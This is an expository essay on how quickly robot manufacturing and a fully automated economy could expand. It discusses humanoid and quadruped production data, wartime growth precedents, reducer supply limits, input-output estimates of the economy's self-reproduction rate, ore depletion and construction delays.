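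Feynman plans to multiply machines at the smallest size and build bigger ones only at the end. He acknowledges that motors and ovens don't shrink well, and that a steel furnace has to be large because a small mass of molten metal loses heat too fast. He guesses that one small steel mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs.

Running a machine shop without people has also been hard. An engineer who commented on Feynman's post described a company that had tried for more than a decade to fully automate its machining. Its cells often ran for six hours or more without help, but robots could not yet do typical machinist's jobs such as changing worn cutting edges and pulling out tangles of metal shavings. Better AI could plausibly solve this, and Feynman's proposal assumes that it will.

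Electricity is a harder problem. Each Autofac uses three kilowatts continuously, and Feynman imagines a billion of them on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic after three years. They would need three terawatts, not much less than the world's average electricity production today. He wants the Autofacs to build windmills, but the number of windmills would then have to double every five weeks too. Binder finds in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* that energy production is the tightest bottleneck in an economy that copies itself with current technology.

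The Autofac also cannot make its own electronics. Feynman would supply each new one with a "starter pack" of about a kilogram, containing circuit boards, copper wire, grinding wheels and other non-steel parts. The pack is a small part of the weight but, as he acknowledges, worth far more per kilogram than the steel. In the last five weeks before the billionth Autofac is built, outside suppliers would have to deliver 500 million packs, or about 100 million a week. For comparison, Xiaomi shipped 165 million phones in all of 2025.

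## How fast robots can be manufactured

Feynman's machine shop has never been built, but factories already mass-produce other kinds of robots, and their records give some idea of how quickly output can grow. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates output and growth for five types.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
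|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoid production has the shortest doubling time in the table, but that figure is also the least reliable. Extending the trend to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids a year, but output started from a tiny base. Most buyers have also wanted humanoids for research or publicity, so past sales are a poor guide to what factories would order if the robots could do useful work. Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more, because companies buy quadrupeds for inspection and security. Chinese makers have cut quadruped prices by more than 90 percent relative to Boston Dynamics, and their cheapest models sell for about $1,600.

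### Humanoid output and prices in 2026

Humanoid output has kept growing almost as fast. The market research firm Counterpoint also put the 2025 total at 16,000, in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Its *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, and DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台* (2026) counted another 16,000 in the third quarter. Comparing that quarter with the average of the previous two gives a doubling time of about eight months.

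Other counts for the first half of 2026 differ, probably in part because firms define "humanoid" differently. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, 2026), and IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). A Chinese industry report claims more than 40,000 for China alone (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

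Few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, 13 percent to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics. Industry therefore received about 4,000 robots in six months. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

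IDC counted 18,000 humanoids and $440 million in revenue for 2025, or about $24,000 each (CGTN, 2026). Many were small, and only 1,300 of the 5,200 that AgiBot, the market leader, shipped that year were full-size. Prices may still be falling at its main rival, Unitree. It shipped more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, while its revenue for the first nine months rose only 56 percent, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), though that figure includes its quadrupeds.

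### Growth after a demand shock

If humanoids could suddenly do most manual jobs, orders would far exceed what existing factories could make. Denain and Rivière looked for precedents in wars, when governments wanted far more of a product than industry was making. They compared output's yearly growth factor before and after the jump in demand. A yearly factor of m implies a doubling time of 12 × 0.693/ln(m) months, so output that grows 2.8-fold a year doubles in about eight months.

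| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 5.6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 5.4 months |
| Small attack drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |
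| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range excludes synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, and worldwide drone production, whose growth factor rose only 1.2-fold. The drone figure may understate what determined manufacturers can do, since production for the war in Ukraine grew from the output of small workshops to more than two million drones a year.

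For robots, the range gives doubling times of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots. The method favors slow-growing industries. Output of robot arms grows about 9 percent a year, a growth factor of 1.09, and doubling that factor would raise annual growth to 118 percent. American fighter production made a similar jump, but only after the government redirected whole industries to war work.

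These growth rates are for single products rather than a whole economy. American munitions output grew much faster than manufacturing capital because existing factories switched from civilian goods to munitions. A robot boom could likewise begin with the conversion of plants that make cars, motors and gears, but it would slow once it depended on new plants. Such rates don't last even for a single product, and output of the main synthetic rubber rose only 13 percent in 1945.

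### Factories and the people to run them

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière therefore estimate that a robot factory in China would take six to nine months to build with an unlimited budget, though 10 to 12 months is more usual there. Xiaomi's two plants took longer. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, so converting an old one is attractive. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to make electric vehicles.

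To estimate how much factory space and labor a robot boom would need, Denain and Rivière started from RoboFab, the American plant where Agility Robotics makes its humanoids:

1. RoboFab has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. Assuming it reaches 60 percent of that, it would make about 0.09 robots per square foot, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot of a car plant.
2. Ten million humanoids a year would then need about 110 million square feet, or some 20 plants on the scale of Tesla's factory in Texas.
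3. Building a plant of that size takes about 2,000 people, so 20 would take 40,000.
4. Battery plants employ about as many people as it took to build them, and car plants two to three times as many. The 20 robot plants would therefore need 40,000 to 120,000 operators.

The estimated number of operators could be much too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and at the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would require almost 790,000. Large plants should need fewer people per robot, but it is unclear how many fewer. None of these figures includes workers at the companies that make the parts.

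Even 790,000 workers would be fewer than the 939,000 people who worked in American airframe plants in 1943. Most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, so companies could train people while the factories are under construction. A shortage of assembly workers is therefore unlikely to stop the world from making ten million humanoids a year, although it could delay individual plants.

Labor isn't what limits humanoid output today either. RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, far below its target, and hiring more assembly workers would not bring in the orders it needs to reach that target. If demand jumped, existing plants could use extra workers to run more shifts within three months, provided they could get enough parts. Over two years, extra workers could also help finish new plants sooner, especially in the West.

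### The gearbox limit

Most robot parts are plentiful, including cameras, bearings, batteries and simple motion sensors. Building a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1 percent of the cameras the world already makes. The part most likely to run short is the precision reducer, a gearbox in the robot's joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb.

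Denain and Rivière divided the world's output of each component by the number that a fairly simple humanoid needs:

| Component | Most humanoids a year that current output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for joints that carry heavy loads | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and other tight spaces | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
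| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint position | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at six each. The real limit is lower because industrial robots and other machines need reducers too. Dexterous hands could lower it further. Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand. If each of those 100 actuators needed its own strain wave gear, on top of the dozen elsewhere in the body, the current output of 12 million gears would supply only about 107,000 robots. But much warehouse and light factory work doesn't need such hands, and better software has let robots do precise work with simple grippers.

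In the third quarter of 2026, humanoid makers were producing about 64,000 robots a year, an eighth of the limit set by reducer supply. At the recent pace, production would double three more times and reach that limit in about two years. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts 510,000 humanoids in 2030, roughly that limit, so under ordinary demand reducer makers would have several years to expand. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030, and consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock. Reducers must be made to tolerances of micrometers, but they don't require clean rooms as chips do, and Chinese manufacturers are investing aggressively.

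Extra workers would raise reducer output within three months only where gear-cutting and grinding machines now stand idle for part of the day. Given two years, skilled workers could build and set up more of these machines. Over that period, the reducer shortage would largely reflect a shortage of workers to do this, unless the machine builders were also waiting for castings or controls.

### How many robots by 2030?

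Denain and Rivière combine the limits in a scenario where the demand shock arrives at the end of 2027. By then they expect the world to be making about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds a year. Three years later, output could reach these yearly rates:

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
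| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The wartime growth rates alone would give 10 to 30 million humanoids. The table's figures are lower because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, and parts shortages would ease only after the first year or so. Drone production could increase sooner because people can assemble drones without purpose-built plants.

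The "clearly achievable" range for humanoids, 1.5 to 3 million a year within three years, is cautious. Reaching it from 200,000 a year requires production to double every 9 to 12 months, no faster than the nine-month doubling time that Denain and Rivière assume just before the shock. Reaching 5 to 10 million a year in the same time requires doubling every six to eight months.

If each robot did the work of six people, as Davidson and Hadshar assume, a year's production of ten million capable humanoids would add the equivalent of 60 million workers. But billions of people do physical work, so labor would still be far from unlimited in 2030 even if the shock came on schedule.

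### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), the writer Benjamin Todd reached a much higher figure. He argued that converted car factories could be producing a billion humanoids a year, perhaps in under five years. Like Shulman, he compared cars and robots by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If converted plants were half as efficient, they could make 68 billion kilograms of robots a year, or about 840 million robots at 80 kilograms each.

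Todd expects demand on that scale because robots would become cheap. He starts from a price of about $100,000 and assumes that costs fall 20 percent each time production doubles, so ten doublings would bring the price to about $10,000. A robot that worked around the clock for three years would then cost about 40 cents an hour, or roughly 80 cents with maintenance. Electricity would add three cents. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects this cost to become negligible within six years.

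The floor-space figures from the Epoch AI study imply far fewer robots. At 0.1 cars per square foot, 90 million cars require about 900 million square feet of factory. At 0.09 humanoids per square foot, the same space would produce about 80 million robots, a tenth of Todd's estimate. The humanoid figure is one small plant's target, and larger plants might do much better. But weight is also a poor guide to output, because a humanoid weighs a twentieth as much as a car yet contains dozens of motors and gearboxes that have to be assembled and tested.

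Parts would be an even greater obstacle. A billion humanoids a year would need six billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current output. To reach that output in five years, reducer makers would have to double production every five and a half months, about as fast as American tank production grew during World War II. Car transmission plants could help, since they already cut gears in large numbers, but robot joints tolerate less play. Batteries would also run short. If each robot carried two kilowatt-hours, enough for about seven hours at the 300 watts Todd assumes, a billion robots would use as much battery capacity as the world now makes in a year.

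A reader with factory experience made the same point in a reply to Todd's post. Car plants depend on several tiers of suppliers, and one missing part can stop production. The reader added that humanoids are precision machines, closer to surgical robots or chipmaking equipment than to cars, that each needs calibrating, and that moving them from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. The point about suppliers fits the reducer figures well. The 20-year estimate looks too pessimistic now that AgiBot alone has made 20,000 humanoids, although those robots are less capable than the ones Todd has in mind.

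Todd asks for advice from people who know manufacturing, and says the expansion could take much longer without converted factories. If production doubled every year, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years. In Asterisk's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a sceptic expected 10 to 20 years to pass between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion robots in use, because of the time needed to build factories and get regulatory approvals.

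### Robots and AI in the expansion

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that help build robots and assume that people manage the whole expansion. They expect robot labor to matter only after companies have deployed many capable machines, and then to speed up construction, component production and training. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past ones, but doesn't derive the figure from particular bottlenecks.

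AI management could help before robot labor does, while robots are still very scarce and people do the physical work. Denain and Rivière write that setting up a production line takes more effort than constructing the building around it. Engineers have to install and test precision equipment and work out each step of the process, and Tesla's trouble with its battery modules shows how long this can take. AI could find faults, plan deliveries and help reducer makers choose which machines to order first.

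The first capable robots would add less, because building and running the factories for ten million humanoids a year would take only 80,000 to 160,000 people by the study's main estimate. At a billion a year, the same ratios give 4 million builders and 4 to 12 million operators, or nearly 80 million operators at RoboFab's planned staffing. Suppliers would need many more. Finding and training that many people within a few years would be hard, so robot labor could make a large difference at that scale. Plenty of robots would be available by then, since factories making ten million a year would produce 160,000 in six days.

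## How fast an automated economy could copy itself

Tens of millions of robots are of little use without machines to run, materials to work on and electricity. The growth of a fully automated economy therefore depends on how fast its factories, mines and power stations can produce more of each other. Binder calculates this speed in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, using official records of what American industries buy.

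The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method, called input-output analysis, in the 1930s. Kurz and Salvadori trace its ideas back to classical writers such as William Petty and David Ricardo, and forward to von Neumann. An input-output table has a row and a column for every industry, and each entry shows how much one industry sold to another in a year. American planners later used these tables to study how quickly industry could mobilize for a war with the Soviet Union.

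### A country with two industries

Imagine a country that has only steelworks and machine shops, and as many free workers as it wants. It owns 1,000 identical machines, 600 in steelworks and 400 in machine shops. Each machine in the steelworks makes 10 tons of steel a year, and the steelworks use a fifth of the steel for their own tools and repairs. Each machine in the machine shops builds one new machine a year from 12 tons of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

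| | Used by steelworks | Used by machine shops | Replaces worn-out machines | Adds to the stock | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (tons) | 1,200 | 4,800 | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Machines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The country gains 300 machines a year on a stock of 1,000, a growth rate of 0.30 a year. If it sends 180 of them to the steelworks and 120 to the machine shops, both industries keep growing at that rate and double in about 2.3 years.

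Any other division of the machines gives slower growth:

| Machines in steelworks | Machines in machine shops | New machines a year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 700 | 200 | 0.10 |
| 600 | 400 | 400 | 0.30 |
| 800 | 200 | 200 | 0.10 |

With only 300 machines in the steelworks, most of the machine shops stand idle for lack of steel, while with 800 the country makes 4,000 tons more steel a year than it can use.

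Now suppose the country has only enough workers to run 1,000 machines. Nobody would order another 300 machines, because they would stand idle, so the machine shops might spend three quarters of their time making refrigerators instead. They would build 100 machines a year, just enough to replace the worn-out ones, and growth would stop. Binder explains slow growth today this way, when most of what Americans reinvest only replaces worn-out capital.

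### The general balance

For any number of industries, if nobody consumes anything, output has to cover three uses: inputs, replacement and growth. Economists write this as

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists every industry's yearly output, and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of an industry's yearly output, A gives the inputs it uses up, D gives the replacements for its worn-out capital, and B gives the buildings and machines it needs. For machines in the two-industry country, the equation is 400 = 0 + 100 + 0.30 × 1,000.

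The self-reproduction rate is the largest g for which the equation has a solution with every industry's output above zero. A theorem of matrix algebra guarantees that only one mix of industries achieves this rate. A computer can find that mix even for hundreds of industries.

### What the American tables give

Binder uses the 2017 tables, the latest detailed set, which cover 398 industries. Other government data show how much equipment and how many buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, and buildings 2 to 4 percent. He adds the roads, water systems and public power companies that industry depends on, which brings total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

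The resulting rates depend on how long plants run and what it costs to replace workers:

| How long plants run | Free labor | Robots and computing priced in | Robots and computing ten times as expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current hours | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full capacity within current shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Day and night, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

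If labor were free and plants kept their current hours, the economy would double in about 14 months. Including the cost of robots and computing lengthens this to 15 months. If labor were free and every plant ran all 168 hours of the week, the economy would double in six months. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows. Construction delays and a switch away from fossil fuels would slow growth in all these cases.

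The top row slightly understates the cost of labor because Binder assumes that a robot works around the clock and replaces about four people. In a plant that runs one shift, it would replace only one.

The bottom row is probably too high as well. For mines, Binder appears to use the average miner's 46-hour week, which makes it look as if mines could run more than three times as long, but many large mines already run day and night. He also assumes that machines wear out with age, regardless of how much they are used. If they wore out in proportion to output, the 1.38 would fall by about 0.09.

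The economy that grows this fast looks very different from today's:

| Industry | Multiple of today's share | Share of output at the fastest growth | Share today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 16 | 17.1% | 1.1% |
| Primary metals | 11 | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Fabricated metal products | 6.4 | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Electronics | 5.8 | 6.4% | 1.1% |
| Construction | 4.1 | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| Motor vehicles | 3.4 | 6.2% | 1.8% |
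| Robots | | 1.4% | |
| Data centers | | 0.5% | |

Binder warns against taking the dollar shares literally, since prices would change as industries expanded. Even so, the United States has far too few machine builders and metal producers to grow at close to 0.56 a year now, and it would have to build up those industries first.

### What labor adds

The price of robot labor has little effect on the growth rate in the central case. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot and $425,000 of data center equipment that does the mental work of about 130 workers. Together, this equipment costs roughly 15 cents for each dollar of yearly wages it replaces. Making it free would raise the growth rate at current hours by only 9 percent, from 0.56 to 0.61.

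But Binder goes too far when he writes that even a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, such an increase cuts the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.33 and lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to 25. Growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards, but a price of $300,000 per robot would slow it considerably.

Having enough workers matters far more than getting them free, for two reasons. First, plants can run at night, which raises the growth rate from 56 to 79 percent a year, or to 126 percent if they never stop. Much of the extra output could come within three months if the supply of materials kept up. Second, new factories become worth building, so the economy can reinvest what it now consumes. This reinvestment accounts for most of the gap between today's growth of a few percent a year and Binder's 56 percent,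 but the change takes years because industry first has to build the machines that make machines.

Once every plant runs all week and all output goes into new capital, more workers do not speed up growth. In the two-industry country, if all 1,000 machines were already running nonstop, a million extra workers could not raise the number of new machines built that year above 400. Growth would then depend on how much each machine produces and how long it lasts.

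### Poorer ores

Rapid growth would also use up the best mineral deposits. Copper is the most important case among metals industry uses in bulk. Miners dug ore with about 2 percent copper in 1900 and dig ore with about 0.5 percent today. Halving the copper content means crushing twice as much rock for the same amount of copper, which takes roughly twice as much equipment. Since most of the copper ever mined is still in use, doubling the capital stock would require mining about as much copper as has ever been mined.

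| Size of the economy | Copper in the poorest ore mined | Mining equipment per ton of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

Poorer metal ores would hardly slow growth, because mining makes up only about 1 percent of output. With plants running day and night, Binder starts from a rate of 0.79. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed five times as much capital, the rate would fall to 0.78, and at 20 times it would fall to 0.75. He estimates that poorer ores would realistically lower the rate by about 0.02, and thinks even that is too high because manufacturers would switch to other materials. Aluminum, for example, can replace copper in most wiring if the wires are thicker. Oil and gas are a more serious problem, since needing five times the capital there would reduce the rate to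 0.58.

The estimate for copper becomes unreliable beyond a tenfold expansion. In ore with less than about 0.1 percent copper, the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock minerals, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Some rarer metals would run short sooner. Certain hydrogen plants need iridium, and the world produces only seven or eight tons of it a year. High-temperature magnets depend on dysprosium, and mining it would take about seven times as much capital per ton in an economy ten times as large. Since robots could dig more ore but not make it richer, industry would have to use other designs or accept the extra energy and capital required.

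The calculation also treats poorer deposits only as more expensive. It does not show whether companies could find and open new mines fast enough to keep up with an economy that doubles every year.

### Older methods would grow faster

The 2017 tables describe factories that companies designed when workers were expensive. In the third part of the series, Binder calculates the same rate from American tables going back to 1947. With free labor, the 1947 economy could have copied itself more than twice as fast as the 2017 economy. Its rate would have been above 1.2 a year, and its doubling time below seven months.

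As wages rose, companies replaced workers with machines, so each worker produced more but each ton of steel required more equipment. Binder imagines a 1947 mill with fifty workers and a 2017 mill with five workers but far more machinery. At human wages, the newer mill is cheaper to run. But if a robot costs about 8 percent of the wage it replaces, the older mill becomes more attractive because it takes less capital to build.

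Binder then uses a computer to choose the best method for each product from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to those of at least some earlier years to be compared. Each old method comes with all its inputs, so choosing a 1972 aluminum smelter also means using the buildings and legal services of 1972. Most of the methods chosen for heavy materials come from the oldest tables, and most of those for machinery come from 1987.

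He also considers changes that do not depend on old tables. Automated companies would not need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. AI could bring average plants closer to the best ones. Companies could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of the capital stock for most of that time. The rates below assume that plants run day and night, that robots and computing cost what Binder expects, and that AI shortens construction delays.

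| Methods | Growth rate |
|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 |
| 2017 methods, without anything that exists only for human staff | 0.88 |
| The same, with better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labor per machine | 1.28–1.41 |
| Best old or new method for the most comparable products, without anything for human staff | 1.12 |
| Best old or new method for all 97, with better management and shorter-lived equipment too | 1.69–1.84 |

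Binder's central estimate is a rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

The saving on offices and staff services is the most convincing of these changes. The figures for shorter-lived equipment are much weaker, because the AI model Claude estimated how far engineers could cut the cost of each type without any measurements. The figures for old methods are also uncertain, because Binder applies the running hours of 2017 plants to every year. If factories in 1947 already ran longer hours, he overstates how much more they could have produced.

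The price of labor hardly matters as long as every factory keeps its 2017 methods. These results show that it matters more once companies can choose their methods again, because cheap labor lets them build plants with less machinery, and machinery is what limits growth.

### Why the actual economy grew so slowly

American capital grew by 3.9 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Average annual growth rates of labor productivity, capital, and IT hardware*. At that pace it doubles in about 18 years. The 1947 tables imply that it could have grown up to about 30 times as fast, so the ability of machines to make more machines did not limit its growth.

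A shortage of workers is a plausible explanation, since companies had little reason to build factories they could not staff. But households also wanted houses, cars and clothes, and most industries existed to supply them. Binder's calculation removes both the labor shortage and household consumption, so it cannot show how much each mattered.

Periods of unusually high investment provide partial evidence of how fast industry can expand. Even during the Second World War, American manufacturing capital grew by only about 11 percent a year, though much of industry was making weapons, which do not add to productive capacity.

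China's growth is harder to reconcile with Binder's calculation that an automated economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. For three decades after 1980, China's economy grew by about 10 percent a year, doubling about every seven years, even though it could draw on hundreds of millions of farm workers and, in the later years, invested more than 40 percent of its output. It fell short of the calculated speed partly because much of the investment went into apartments and roads, and partly because farm workers could not immediately do the jobs of engineers and machinists. Skilled robots would remove the skills shortage.

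### How far to trust the tables

Input-output analysis assumes that each industry uses one fixed mix of inputs, and that doubling its output takes exactly twice as much of every input. Christ (1955), in *A Review of Input-Output Analysis*, wrote that the fixed mix conflicts with standard economics, in which companies change their mix of inputs when prices change. Critics called the doubling assumption unrealistic for industries such as railroads, which have to lay track before they can carry anything. Christ concluded that only tests against real data could show where the method was useful.

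The early tests gave mixed results. Leontief used a 1939 table to estimate what 13 industries produced in 1929 from what final buyers bought that year. His typical error was $0.24 billion, compared with $1.54 billion for a simple rule that scales each industry's output with final purchases of its product. But with a different table of nine industries, the error was $1.65 billion. Marvin Hoffenberg of the Bureau of Labor Statistics tested the method on 25 industries for five years between 1929 and 1937. His errors averaged 12 to 14 percent, about the same as the simple rule's. In the method's best-known success, Leontief projected in 1945 how much steel the country would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

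None of these tests involved a change as large as a sixteenfold rise in machinery's share of output. Binder's estimate assumes fixed recipes, which probably biases it downward, because companies would choose better methods as prices changed. It also assumes that every industry can expand in proportion, which could bias it upward.

Measuring goods in dollars causes few problems as long as the dollars correspond to goods. If the price of steel doubled, the tables would show twice the dollar value of steel leaving the mills and entering the machine shops, and the growth rate would stay the same. But Ireland's rate comes out at 1.14 because multinational companies book profits there that Irish factories did not earn. Excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data also look faulty, Binder finds rates from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France.

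The American tables are also less detailed than their 398 industries suggest. The figures for how much capital each industry needs cover only about 70 broad groups, and every industry in a group gets the same value. This matters because capital largely determines the growth rate. Still, the rate does not depend heavily on the number of industries: it is 0.57 with 71 industries, according to the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and 0.61 with 398.

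A scarce part may not show up in any of these tables. Suppose every machine in the two-industry country needs a special bearing, and the only plant that makes it can expand by 15 percent a year. Once the country used up any spare bearings, it could grow by no more than 15 percent a year, but a table that counted bearings as machinery would still show 30 percent. The gearboxes in robot joints and the cast blades in gas turbines are real examples of such parts. Commenting as djbinder, Binder doubted that chips would hold back growth but said he might have missed such a limit if chips were hidden within a larger sector. Robots could eventually help build more bearing plants, so hidden shortages like this threaten the first few doublings more than the long-run growth rate.

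The largest assumption is that machines can do every job in the supply chain, including any that now look likely to stay with people. Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically also depends on this assumption. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder objected that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. The objection is fair, because input-output tables don't show when a robot will be able to wire a factory or repair a machine tool.

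## Delays, energy and chips on the way to rapid growth

Binder's growth rate of 0.79 a year for plants that run day and night applies only if new capital starts producing at once. In practice, steel and machinery sit in unfinished buildings for months or years, and an economy that doubles every year would grow a great deal in that time. Sceptics can also point out that industry today makes few machines, that solar panels take a long time to generate as much energy as was used to make them, and that companies have never expanded advanced chipmaking nearly this fast.

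### How delays slow growth

Suppose each unit of capital produces *a* units of new capital a year, and new capital takes L years to start working. The capital that starts working today was the output of L years ago, when the economy was smaller. At a steady growth rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL), so

g = a × e^(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides because the faster the economy grows, the smaller it was, relative to its present size, when it made the capital now coming into use. The equation can be solved by trial and error. With a = 1 and a one-year delay, a guess of g = 1 makes the right side 0.37, and a guess of 0.5 makes it 0.61. The two sides agree at 0.57.

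| Yearly output per unit of capital (a) | No delay | Half a year | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

In the first row, the doubling time rises from about 8 months without a delay to 12, 15 and 20 months as the delay lengthens. At a one-year delay, doubling *a*, the output per unit of capital, raises the growth rate by only 50%, from 0.57 to 0.85, and a tenfold increase in *a* triples it. Doubling the growth rate would take about 3.5 times as much output per unit of capital, or twice as much with half the delay. Robots that keep factories running at night raise *a*, and robots that build factories faster reduce the delay, L, so each kind of robot makes the other more valuable.

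*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this reasoning to all American industries, with separate delays for buildings and equipment. These are the growth rates if plants run day and night:

| Average delay for buildings | No equipment delay | 0.1 year for equipment | 0.5 year for equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 year | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
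| 2 years | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Binder thinks robot crews could build large plants in three to six months. He counts only half the construction time as delay because builders buy materials gradually, so the foundations sit unused for the whole project but the last machines for almost no time. His summary case allows six months for buildings and one month for equipment. It also doubles the capital needed for mining, to account for poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels. Growth then falls to 0.59 per year, a doubling time of 14 months, or to 0.95 per year if plants run nonstop.

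Counting half the total time understates the delay for plants that start up slowly, because during commissioning the entire factory has been built but isn't yet producing. If construction takes a year and commissioning another three months, the average delay is nine months, while half the total would be seven and a half. Fanuc expected its laser plant to take two to three years after opening to reach full output, though weak demand may have been part of the reason.

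### Queues and permits

In a later calculation, Binder gives each industry its own delay but leaves out the time orders spend in suppliers' queues. He allows three months to make a large transformer, although buyers in 2026 waited more than two years for one. He also leaves out all regulatory and administrative time, and assumes that robots match the fastest demonstrated building times.

Leaving out queues is reasonable for an economy already growing steadily. Queues form when demand outgrows capacity, and in steady growth transformer plants expand as fast as their customers. In the first few years, though, queues are a real obstacle. Binder's separate model of those years partly allows for this by limiting each industry to its installed capacity. But that model treats all electrical equipment as one industry and assumes a planner who knows future demand. Real suppliers have to guess, and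 turbine makers are wary after badly overbuilding in the early 2000s.

Excluding regulation is harder to defend. A company can apply for a permit before it buys any steel, so a wait of known length ties up little capital. But a finished factory ties up much more if it stands idle until the grid connection or operating permit arrives. With a = 1, an extra half-year of idleness would cut growth from 0.70 to 0.57, and robots could do little to shorten the delay.

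By Binder's figures, the economy would still double in about 17 months if buildings were delayed by an average of two years, which is roughly the delay that four-year construction projects would cause. This accounts for rules that slow construction, but none of the delays in the model represents a government limit on how many power plants or mines companies may build. The figures therefore support a weaker claim than Forethought's summary of its interview with Binder, which says that annual doubling holds "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation."

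### Why the first doubling takes longer

The rates given so far apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. Today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services, and machinery accounts for only about 1 percent of American output. So machine makers would have to spend their first few years mostly building machines for their own use.

Imagine a country with 1,000 machines, of which 900 make consumer goods and 100 make machines. Each of those 100 builds one new machine a year, and a tenth of all machines wear out, so the country can only replace what it loses. Robots then take over the night shift in the machine shops and double their output. If the country keeps its consumption constant and gives every additional machine to the machine shops, it expands like this:

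| Year | New machines built | Replacements | Total machines at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 400 | 110 | 1,390 |
| 3 | 980 | 139 | 2,231 |

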